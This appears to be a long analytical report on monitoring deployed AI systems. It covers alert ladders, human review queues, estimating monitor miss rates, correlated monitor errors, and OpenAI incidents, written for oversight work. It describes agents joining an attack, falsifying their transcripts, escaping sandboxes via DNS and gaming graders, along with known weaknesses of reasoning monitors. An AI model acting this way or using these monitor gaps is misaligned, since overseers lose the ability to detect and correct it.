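Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors reading models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, to measure everything the models could do. It was reasonable not to block the agents during a test, but that goal did not justify leaving them unmonitored, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered the models' scores.

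An outside investigation supports the view that the main problem was coverage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' sessions and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and then took part anyway, and even a fairly simple monitor could have flagged those passages.

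OpenAI's later tests support the same conclusion. In preliminary experiments on a sample of the agents' sessions, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This second claim deserves some caution because OpenAI used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour, and a monitor will usually do better on a case its designers have already studied. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the claim either, as Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies.

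Even occasional sampling might have helped. The evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 3% of them, and a random sample of 100 sessions would very probably have included at least one. In the first few hours, though, only about 50 agents had found the board, so the chance would have been about 12%. The volume of messages was already a simpler and stronger signal by then. Those first agents had sent more than 1,000, and a program could have counted the unusual entries in the software store without understanding them.

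OpenAI could also have concentrated its monitoring on the riskiest tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A firm that can't monitor every session closely could start with long sessions on tasks that no model has completed.

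The incident suggests that a single agent's session is sometimes also too small a unit to monitor. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the group. Someone who read only one of those sessions might see a puzzling mistake. To recognise the purpose, a monitor would need to connect sessions that OpenAI had intended to keep separate.

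### The limits of stored records

Reviewing records afterwards is slow and expensive when agents have produced a lot of text. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their experiments and their reading of the records used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents falsified some of what the transcript appeared to show, although always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may be compatible, since an intact log can contain a misleading entry. Either way, a reviewer should compare an agent's transcript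 with records that the agent cannot write to, such as network logs.

### The coverage OpenAI promised

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its next generation of models, the Astra class, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. It eventually aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. It also plans a common baseline of security monitoring for its research systems, with more sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alert when an agent accesses them.

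The alerting system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This is far faster than eight days, but on July 11 the agents took only 26 minutes to go from first seeing confidential data on a Hugging Face server to posting live credentials on the message board. When agents move that fast, an alert helps most if it comes during their preparations, which in this case lasted days.

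### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

These plans depend on monitors being able to interpret a model's reasoning. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its documentation a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is roughly how much evidence of misbehaviour a monitor can find in the model's written reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output.

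OpenAI separately acknowledged that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but said the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of the model concealing its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and took this to mean that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In its tests, Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

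A test that tells a model to evade the monitor measures whether it can, but not how often it would in ordinary work. The July agents ran on other models, but they tried to falsify their transcripts without being told to. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders, but a reasoning monitor is also automated, so agents might try to mislead it too.

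Gizmodo reports that OpenAI promised to deploy the new model with additional monitoring of its reasoning. More monitoring helps if the existing monitor overlooks evidence or if some sessions have no monitor, but it can't reveal plans the model never wrote down. In the earlier example, where the reasoning revealed 60% of harmful plans, even a perfect monitor of the reasoning would miss the other 40%, and the firm would have to detect those from the agent's actions.

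Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that runs data through the same internal layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Some outside experts feared that other firms would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

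A deployer such as the benefits office can at least ask its provider for the reasoning monitor's miss rate on each new version of the model, because the rate the provider measured on GPT-5.6 Sol may be far lower than the rate on Astra.

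## From alert to intervention

Suppose the benefits office's program sends an alert at six on a Friday evening. The cumulative sum for housing questions has crossed its limit, which probably means the assistant has started getting more of them wrong. The assistant will keep answering about 4,000 questions an hour until a person or the program intervenes. The program's response could range from recording the alert to switching the assistant off.

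### The ladder of responses

The table lists nine responses, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds and costs are estimates for a service like the office's.

| Response | How fast it acts | How reversible it is | What a mistaken use costs | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | At once | Nothing to reverse | Storage, and some privacy | Program |
| Notify | Seconds to send, perhaps hours until someone reads it | Nothing to reverse | A few minutes of someone's attention | Program |
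| Human review | Minutes, plus the wait in the queue | Fully | Staff time, and a delay if the program holds the answer | Program refers, person judges |
| Limit speed or permissions | Seconds | Fully, in seconds | Slower service and unfinished tasks | Program |
| Block one output | Seconds or less | Easily, if the claimant is still there | One person goes without a good answer | Program |
| Hand the request to another model | Seconds | Easily | A weaker or slower answer | Program |
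| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Mostly, by reinstalling the newer version | Everyone loses the newer version's improvements | Person |
| Suspend | Seconds | Technically simple, but checks can take days | Everyone loses the service for a while | Program for a short time, then a person |
| Shut down | Seconds to stop | Hard, once staff and contracts have gone | Everyone loses the service for months or for good | Person |

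The office doesn't have to take these steps in order. On Friday evening it could withhold answers about housing, send claimants who ask about it to a phone line, and keep answering questions on every other topic.

Rolling back to an earlier version can be quick. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that degraded one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35 before engineers reversed it. The change went to a group of servers that mainly handled low-priority work but also ran part of the live service. An office that suspends one component could also disrupt others unexpectedly, so it should know beforehand what depends on that component. A rollback helps only if the new version introduced the fault. It won't fix an assistant that is quoting last month's housing rules, for example, if the earlier version relies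 on the same rules.

### Which steps can be automatic

A program can safely take a step by itself if staff can undo it quickly and a mistake affects few people. Blocking a single answer usually qualifies, and so does limiting an agent's speed. If the agent that sent needless letters to 3,000 claimants had been limited to 50 an hour, the job would have taken 60 hours, and a caseworker would have had time to notice the mistake.

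Rollbacks and long suspensions affect everyone, and the right choice depends on what caused the fault and what claimants can use instead. A person should make that choice but may be asleep when the alert arrives. The office can let the program suspend housing answers for two hours and page a duty manager, who ends or extends the suspension. Stock exchanges use short automatic halts in a similar way.

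The office also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes a pause the default for the most severe research alerts, unless staff have conclusive evidence of a false alarm. That rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, because the on-call staff's explanation for the network scanning was plausible but not conclusive.

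Different people can be responsible for different steps. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist overrides a single finding, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, and a committee limits its use to certain groups of patients. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. At the benefits office, that means the duty manager should know before Friday whether she may switch off housing answers without calling anyone.

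### Human review as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat human monitoring as a signal detection task. A reviewer gathers evidence, such as a figure that contradicts the benefit rules, until she has enough to justify intervening. Some acceptable answers look suspicious and some harmful ones look fine, so she will make both false alarms and misses.

Signal detection theory separates two causes of those mistakes. One is how well she can tell real problems from false alarms, which the theory measures as

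d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The other is her criterion, the amount of evidence she demands before she acts.

For example, the classifier that looks for leaks of personal data raises about 1,000 alerts a day, but leaks are rare, so only about 10 of those alerts are real. If reviewers recognise 95% of the real leaks and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, their d′ is about 3.3. They would then confirm nine or ten leaks, along with about 50 answers that leaked nothing, so about five out of six confirmations would be wrong.

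After a week of this, the reviewers will probably demand more evidence. If they cut their false alarm rate to 1% and their d′ stays at 3.3, they catch 83% of the leaks, which may be a sensible trade. But if they are also tired and their d′ falls to 2.3, they catch only about half.

The two problems need different remedies. A manager can change the criterion by telling reviewers how much worse a missed leak is than a needless intervention. She can raise d′ only by improving the evidence or the reviewers' ability to use it. Gaube and colleagues ask whether reviewers have the right information, can detect the relevant cues in it, and interpret those cues correctly. A caseworker who sees only the assistant's last reply lacks the right information if the claimant mentioned her partner four messages earlier.

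A correct judgment has no effect unless the reviewer can act on it. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires authority, skill, willingness, an accurate understanding of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. They applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them.

### A queue of 1,000 alerts

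Reviewing 1,000 alerts at five minutes each takes 83 hours. If each reviewer spends seven hours of a shift on alerts, the office needs about twelve reviewers a day. It would have to employ about 17 to cover weekends, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Ten reviewers could clear only 840 alerts a day, and after ten days the backlog would be 1,600, or nearly two days' work. Twelve could barely keep up. If alerts arrive at random during the shift and some take longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives a long-run average wait of about 50 minutes with twelve reviewers and three minutes with thirteen. An office that staffs for the average load will have long delays, and it should at least put the most serious alerts first.

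Hospitals have good data on what frequent alerts do to people. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

Those figures describe the load on nurses but not how they responded to it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study found no effect of workload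 itself and no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. Some of the decline may reflect clinicians correctly dismissing useless reminders.

The finding about repeats suggests that the office should group its alerts. If 400 of the day's 1,000 alerts concern the same misread housing rule, a caseworker can read ten of them and make one decision for all 400. That cuts the day's reading to 610 alerts, which eight reviewers can manage.

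AI companies seem to publish little comparable data. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses its new system for stopping research jobs, or how many false alerts have led to interventions. The hospital results may not transfer exactly, but Gaube and colleagues cite extensive research showing that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring. They also warn that productivity targets can reward reviewers for quickly accepting an AI system's outputs. At the benefits office, a target of 100 alerts a day would reward such haste, because a careful reviewer can read only 84.

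### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Rao and colleagues list sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, among the problems that have appeared after deployment. In the best-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

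A week later, OpenAI described what it had missed in a post. Its tests before release had looked good, and so had a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

Some of those numbers were poor evidence. The update's training relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also measured what users liked. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model could do better in both training and the trial. The testers' unease was vaguer, but flattery was less likely to sway them.

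OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, which quickly reduced the flattery but did not remove its cause. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when the measurements look good. The benefits office could adopt the same rule, so that a caseworker who finds a new version "pushy" can delay its release without first inventing a metric.

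### Handing a request to another model

An oversight program can send a request it flags to a different model instead of refusing it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. When classifiers detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, they routed the request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of hacking. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that people doing legitimate security work might be rerouted by mistake.

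If an alert switches the user to another model, a false alarm leads to a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the provider can set a lower threshold for alerts. But users who aren't told about the switch may blame themselves or the original model for the poor result. A tester who doesn't know about it could also attribute the second model's answers to the first.

Falling back to a second model works when that model lacks the dangerous capability or doesn't share the fault. At the benefits office, a second model that reads the same outdated housing document will probably give the same wrong answer. A fixed page checked by a caseworker would be a better fallback for housing questions, even though it can't respond to a claimant's circumstances.

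### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. It contacted an outside chatbot through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up the addresses of websites. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says one of its monitors caught the incident. OpenAI halted the training run and then paused training of its most capable models more widely.

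News reports differ on the reason for the wider pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents on US government websites, which the company had disclosed hours earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to the model's internet access. The second explanation fits the dates better. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that an 11-day pause ended on October 1, which means it began on September 20, several days before the disclosure.

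During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to use or that OpenAI missed.

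The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's repairs. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's claim that it was ready to resume.

OpenAI has continued to release models despite the pause. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems arise, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

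### A faster way to stop

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number, which it must include with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a researcher or a monitor has ended the job, Control Room refuses the request.

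Researchers write many different programs and change them often, so OpenAI can't rely on each program to stop itself. The control is therefore in the software that runs the models. As CIOL points out, a researcher's program may keep running after Control Room has revoked its authorisation, but it gets no more output from the model.

A stop instruction takes up to 35 seconds to work, because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. The time before the instruction matters much more, because OpenAI's alert and the staff's check can each take up to 30 minutes. If both do, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor can also pause a job directly, without waiting for staff, when the risk is high enough.

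Fast detection requires extra computation. OpenAI uses a monitoring cascade whose first stage checks the model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it produces. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models.

### Returning to service

Restarting a system should require stronger evidence than the absence of an alert. Suppose the office suspends the assistant when caseworkers find 20 or more errors in 1,000 answers, and restores it as soon as a sample contains fewer than 20. If the fault remains and the true error rate is 2%, a sample will pass by chance about 47% of the time. The office could then suspend and restore the assistant every few days without anyone repairing it.

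A second, lower threshold prevents most of this. If the office restores the assistant only when it makes 10 errors or fewer, a version with a 2% error rate passes only about 1% of the time. A repaired assistant with an error rate of 0.6%, its rate before launch, passes about 96% of the time. The office shouldn't set the limit much lower, because even at 10, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% fails about four times in ten.

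While the assistant is suspended, there are no live answers to sample, so the office can have it draft replies to real questions and show the drafts only to caseworkers. The office can then restore one topic at a time, starting with those the fault didn't affect.

OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident. The company says it stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job which work could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research. As of August 18, a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

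A threshold is a better basis for intervention than a date. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the delay to strengthen its safeguards, and no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory by January. This condition is useful, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has met it without knowing what counts as satisfactory.

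### If the monitor fails

The office also has to decide what the assistant should do when the monitor stops working. The assistant can "fail closed", which means it stops, or "fail open", which means it carries on without monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* fails closed, so the models produce no output if the service goes down or someone tampers with it.

Failing closed makes sense for agents that might interfere with their own monitoring, because otherwise an agent could escape its restrictions by breaking the monitor. The July agents had read credentials for a security tool's sensors, so this danger is plausible. Failing closed mainly inconveniences researchers, who have to wait.

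At the benefits office, a monitor outage would affect claimants. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is out of action for nearly nine hours a year. If the assistant stopped answering during those hours (failing closed), about 36,500 questions would go unanswered. If it kept answering (failing open), claimants would receive about 290 extra wrong answers, assuming that 1% of its answers are wrong and the monitor normally blocks 80% of those. Many offices would reasonably choose to keep the assistant answering during a short outage, record everything and check it afterwards. They could still stop it from changing claims or opening files until the monitor was working again.

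### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these responses depend on the provider controlling the computers that run the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run a copy. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety checks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the model back after releasing it.

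Once people have downloaded a model, the provider can still remove the download page, change the licence or publish a corrected version, but none of these affects the copies they already have. The provider can't see what those copies produce, so it doesn't get an alert. A user who dislikes a safety filter can also run the model without it. The provider therefore has most of its influence before release.

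Deployers can still intervene in their own copies. If the benefits office ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could block answers, limit permissions or shut the assistant down without asking anyone. It could also keep an earlier version indefinitely, and no provider could change the model without the office knowing. Companies that host open models for customers can stop serving one. But nobody can stop a copy on the computer of someone who wants to misuse it.

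### Authority to act and the danger of shutdown

Detection by people without authority to act can help, but only when someone with authority listens, which may be days later. In the GPT-4o case, users who complained could not withdraw the update themselves, but their reports helped persuade OpenAI to do so. Expert testers had noticed something before release, when acting on it would have been easier, but their warning didn't stop the launch.

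Giving the program authority to shut everything down creates a different danger, that a false alarm will stop an assistant that is working normally. Under the figures used to set the tolerance, an acceptable answer is worth $2 and a wrong one does $198 of damage. Say an alert arrives in the evening and the assistant will answer 50,000 questions before a manager can look into it. At its normal error rate of 0.6%, those answers are worth about $40,000 overall. If the rate has risen to 3%, they do about $200,000 of net damage. An automatic shutdown is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a one in six chance of being correct.

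That result depends on claimants being able to get advice elsewhere. If they can't that night, an acceptable answer might be worth $10. At a 3% error rate, the assistant would then still do about $188,000 more good than harm overnight, so a complete shutdown would be a mistake even if the alert was correct.

Withholding answers only on the affected topic avoids much of the dilemma. If housing questions are a tenth of the total and account for the whole rise in errors, about a quarter of the housing answers are wrong. Withholding all housing answers overnight would prevent roughly $200,000 of net damage, even if each acceptable answer is worth $10, and the other nine tenths of the service would keep running. The office can let the program do this automatically if it monitors each topic separately and has a phone line or a checked page ready for the claimants it turns away.

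## Checking the monitor itself

The benefits office can count its monitor's false alarms because a caseworker eventually reads each alert, but a miss produces no alert to read. If the classifier that checks for leaked personal data raises no alerts for a week, the log looks the same whether nothing leaked or the classifier missed a leak. To find misses, the office can plant known cases, review a sample of the outputs the monitor passed, run a second monitor, or trace problems that outsiders report.

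### Planted cases

Suppose staff write 500 answers that leak a claimant's data and feed them to the classifier, without sending them to anyone. It flags all 500. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 0.6%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on such cases is below about 0.6%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this limit. A single miss would have raised the limit to about 0.95%.

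The limit applies only to the kind of leak that staff planted. Suppose all 500 planted answers contain a stranger's name and reference number, but only 60% of real leaks do. The other 40% describe a stranger's circumstances without naming the person, and the classifier misses half of those. It then misses at least 20% of all leaks, even though it caught every planted one. Planting more answers with names and reference numbers wouldn't reveal the problem.

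Real incidents are one source of more varied cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. But the monitors' designers had already studied that incident. The escape through DNS queries in September is better evidence because it wasn't a staged test. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Still, one detection doesn't show what share of escapes the monitors miss.

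Planted cases can also look artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that newer models easily spot inconsistencies in test environments that seemed realistic to earlier models. In one of its studies, OpenAI was surprised to find that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates were inaccurate. The study tested the models being monitored, but a monitor built on a language model might also treat contrived cases differently from real ones.

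### Reviewing what the monitor passed

Random review avoids the problem of artificial cases. On a typical day, the office's error classifier flags 3,000 answers, of which caseworkers confirm about 1,030 as materially wrong. Suppose they also read 3,000 random answers from the 97,000 that it passed, and find eight wrong ones. That implies about 260 errors among all the passed answers. Added to the 1,030 confirmed errors, they make a total of 1,290, of which the classifier missed about 20%. Because the reviewers found only eight errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 33%. But the estimate covers every kind of error that caseworkers can recognise, in the proportions claimants receive them.

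Reading a sample of the answers a monitor passed works poorly for finding rare harms. If the leak classifier misses one leak a day, caseworkers who read 3,000 of the answers it passed that day have only a 3% chance of seeing the leak.

OpenAI partly automates this kind of review. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, the company takes a random 5% of the activity that its first-stage monitor clears and sends it to the next stage, where a model reviews it. A single missed session has a 5% chance of a second look. If the monitor misses the same misbehaviour in 60 sessions, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewing model still has to recognise it.

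None of this helps with activity that never reaches a monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside testers found such gaps at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A monitor that catches 98% of the harmful actions it reads will miss about 12% of all harmful actions if a tenth of them never reach it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test a developer's claim about what its monitors cover separately from its claim that they would detect a rogue agent.

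### Comparing two monitors

Adding a second monitor makes it possible to estimate misses without knowing in advance which answers are harmful. Suppose two monitors check the same traffic and each catches 90 harmful answers, 81 of which are caught by both. The second monitor therefore caught 90% of the answers the first one caught. If it catches the same share of all harmful answers, its 90 are 90% of the total, so there were 100. Together the monitors caught 99, so by this estimate they both missed one.

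This estimate is reliable only if the monitors err independently. Suppose there are again 100 harmful answers and each monitor misses 10, but the two tend to miss the same ones, so six get past both. Together they find 94, of which both caught 86. The same calculation now gives a total of 90 × 90 / 86, or about 94.2. The office would conclude that it had found nearly all the harmful answers, although six had reached claimants.

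*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It considers every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' responses, including sets in which their errors are correlated. If one monitor flags an answer and the other passes it, one of them is wrong whichever set is correct, but the office learns much less when both pass it.

### Reports from outside

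Outsiders sometimes notice a monitor's miss first, as Hugging Face did in July. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner firms and developers, so no single organisation sees them all. It also notes that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

But the office can't calculate a miss rate from complaints. If its program withholds every answer it flags, claimants receive only the answers it passed. Every justified complaint is then about a miss, whether the program misses 1% of wrong answers or 50%. The office can still add the wrong answer from each confirmed complaint to its planted cases, so that the set gradually comes to include kinds of error that staff hadn't imagined.

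### Monitors from the same family

Developers often build monitors from their own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note. This is convenient, but a monitor trained on the same data as the operational system may repeat its mistakes. If the benefits assistant wrongly treats a lodger as a partner, a monitor from the same model family may make the same mistake and approve the answer.

A model can also rate its own work too leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions. They presented each action either as material supplied by the user in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. In one test, the models rated their own fixes to software. They rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated the fix in the same reply in which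 they wrote it. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and as 0 when it had leaked them itself.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on planted examples written by people or other models may therefore see almost no bias and set the threshold accordingly. Starting the monitor in a fresh conversation is a simple remedy, but it doesn't address mistakes that come from shared training.

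### Correlated errors

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, both miss the same answer 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. With a miss rate of m and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the general formula is

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

At a correlation of 1, the two monitors miss exactly the same answers, and the second adds nothing.

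In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model judged a less accurate one, it overstated the weaker model's accuracy because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

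The value of a second monitor depends on how often it fails on the same questions as the first. Models that choose the same wrong answer when both fail don't necessarily fail together often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared failures directly, using judges that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table applies this and other correlations from the study to two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful answers.

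| Correlation of errors | Where it comes from | Harmful answers that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | One leading model and one small open-weight model | 1.6% |
| 0.21 | Average among small open-weight judges | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | Leading models from three companies | 6.0% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 10.0% |

The figures hold only if errors in choosing between responses are as correlated as misses of harmful answers, which nobody has shown. They are still a good reason to doubt the 1%. Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues calculate that n judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, at least for the precision of an average. Their ten open-weight judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

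A weaker monitor may therefore be the better second choice. Suppose the office pairs its monitor with a small open-weight model that misses 35% of harmful answers, and the correlation between the two models' misses is 0.07. About 4.5% of harmful answers would then get past both, compared with 6% for the pair of leading models. However, the office would have more false alarms, since a weak model probably also flags many acceptable answers.

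Even a different kind of software may not err independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models" from separate vendors. These judges differ from ordinary language models, but their errors were also correlated with those of language-model judges. Disputable human labels could partly explain the correlation, but the study's data couldn't separate this from shared training or an overly literal reading of the instructions.

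### Training against a monitor

A developer with a good monitor may want to use it in training by penalising whatever it flags. This can reduce misbehaviour, but it also makes the monitor less informative about the misbehaviour that remains.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 sessions. In 50 of these the misbehaviour is crude, and the monitor flags 95% of cases. In the other 50 it is subtle, and the monitor flags 20%. If training then reduces each kind by the percentage the monitor flags, 2.5 crude cases and 40 subtle ones remain. Misbehaviour has fallen by 58%, but alerts have fallen by 82%. The monitor's miss rate has risen from about 43% to 76%, even though the model has learned no new way to hide misbehaviour.

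A model may also learn new ways to earn rewards without doing the task as intended. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that agents' methods for doing this became more complex and harder to detect as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. The researchers thought monitoring agents' written reasoning was promising, since checking agents by hand was unlikely to scale. But if training penalised a model for writing "I'll fake the test result", the model could avoid the penalty either by no longer faking the result or by faking it without writing about it.

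According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company hides a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training. The graders see what the model did, and separate monitors check its reasoning. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for leaving a plan out of its reasoning, but some indirect pressure remains. If a firm trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it may select the one that best evades the monitors.

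Firms also make mistakes when they apply the rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward calculation during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after an earlier, smaller exposure. The incidents show that the firm needed an automatic check on what its graders could see, though they don't show how much the exposure changed the models' reasoning.

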